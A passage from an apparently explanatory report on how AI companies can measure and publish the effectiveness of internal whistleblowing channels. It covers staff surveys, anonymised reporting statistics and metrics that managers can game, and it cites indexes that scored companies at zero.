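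Look-backs find only the missed warnings that led to a visible incident, so the company should also look back after near misses. Fried and Sabin reported that OpenAI disclosed six incidents in September 2026. Each would have been an opportunity for a look-back.

### Asking staff anonymously

Surveys can reveal unreported concerns before anything goes wrong. A company can ask whether staff know where to report, whether they expect a fair review and whether they fear retaliation. It can also ask whether they saw a serious safety problem in the past year and whether they reported it. If 50 people say they saw one and 20 of them say they reported it, the reporting rate is about 40%, though some of the problems may have been less serious than they thought.

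The Future of Life Institute considers it good practice for at least 70% of staff to agree, in an anonymous survey, that they can raise safety concerns without fear. The response rate matters as much as the answers. If 500 of 1,000 employees respond and 350 of them agree, the survey meets the 70% mark, but the share of all staff who agree could be anywhere from 35% to 85%, depending on what the other 500 think. Frightened employees may be especially unlikely to answer a survey from their employer.

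An outside survey may therefore get franker answers. AIWI offers one to staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. To keep out impostors, it recruits through verified routes, asks questions that only insiders could easily answer and checks for inconsistent responses. It also monitors metadata on how people complete the survey, which may put off the most cautious employees. People who already care about whistleblowing will probably be overrepresented, so the results will be better for comparing companies or years than for estimating what all staff think.

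### What companies can publish

A company can publish yearly figures on its channel without describing individual cases. These can include the number of reports, their broad subjects, the share that were anonymous, typical response times and the number of appeals. The company can also publish how many closed reports second reviewers examined and how many they reopened, along with survey results and the survey's response rates.

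Small numbers can still expose the people who report. If a company announces that it received one report about a biological-weapons test in March and confirmed it, the manager of the researcher who filed it will know whom to suspect. The company could combine several years of reports and merge any category with fewer than, say, five into a broader one. It should also check that nobody can recover a hidden number by subtracting one published total from another. An outside auditor could see the full figures and confirm that the summary is accurate.

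Once a figure becomes a target, managers can improve it without improving the channel. Publishing a second figure beside it makes this harder.

| Target | Easy way to meet it | Figure to publish beside it |
|---|---|---|
| Few reports | Hide the form or frighten staff | Share of staff who know and trust the channel |
| Many reports | Encourage trivial complaints | Number of serious problems confirmed |
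| High substantiation rate | Discourage uncertain warnings | Share of planted reports that reviewers caught |
| Fast closure | Dismiss difficult cases | Share of closed reports reopened after a second review |
| No misses found on second review | Recheck only obvious false alarms | How an outsider chose the sample |

Even staff surveys and planted test reports can mislead. Managers can urge staff to give positive answers, and compliance staff can warn reviewers that a planted report is coming. Few public leaks, which the Future of Life Institute counts as a sign of a healthy reporting culture, can also result from a company threatening anyone who leaks. Outsiders should run the tests, and nobody's bonus should depend on the results.

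No leading AI developer appears to publish regular outcome data for its internal channel. The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index, which used evidence up to 3 June, gave all nine companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral) zero for measuring how well their channels work. The eight companies in its *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) had also scored zero, so several written policies improved without any change in this score. The institute gives zero when it finds no information, so some companies may keep such figures privately.

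Other large companies, including Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens, publish whistleblowing statistics every year, according to the institute. When AIWI made the milder request that AI developers publish their whistleblowing policies, one company sent it a cease-and-desist letter, according to The Information, which does not name the company.
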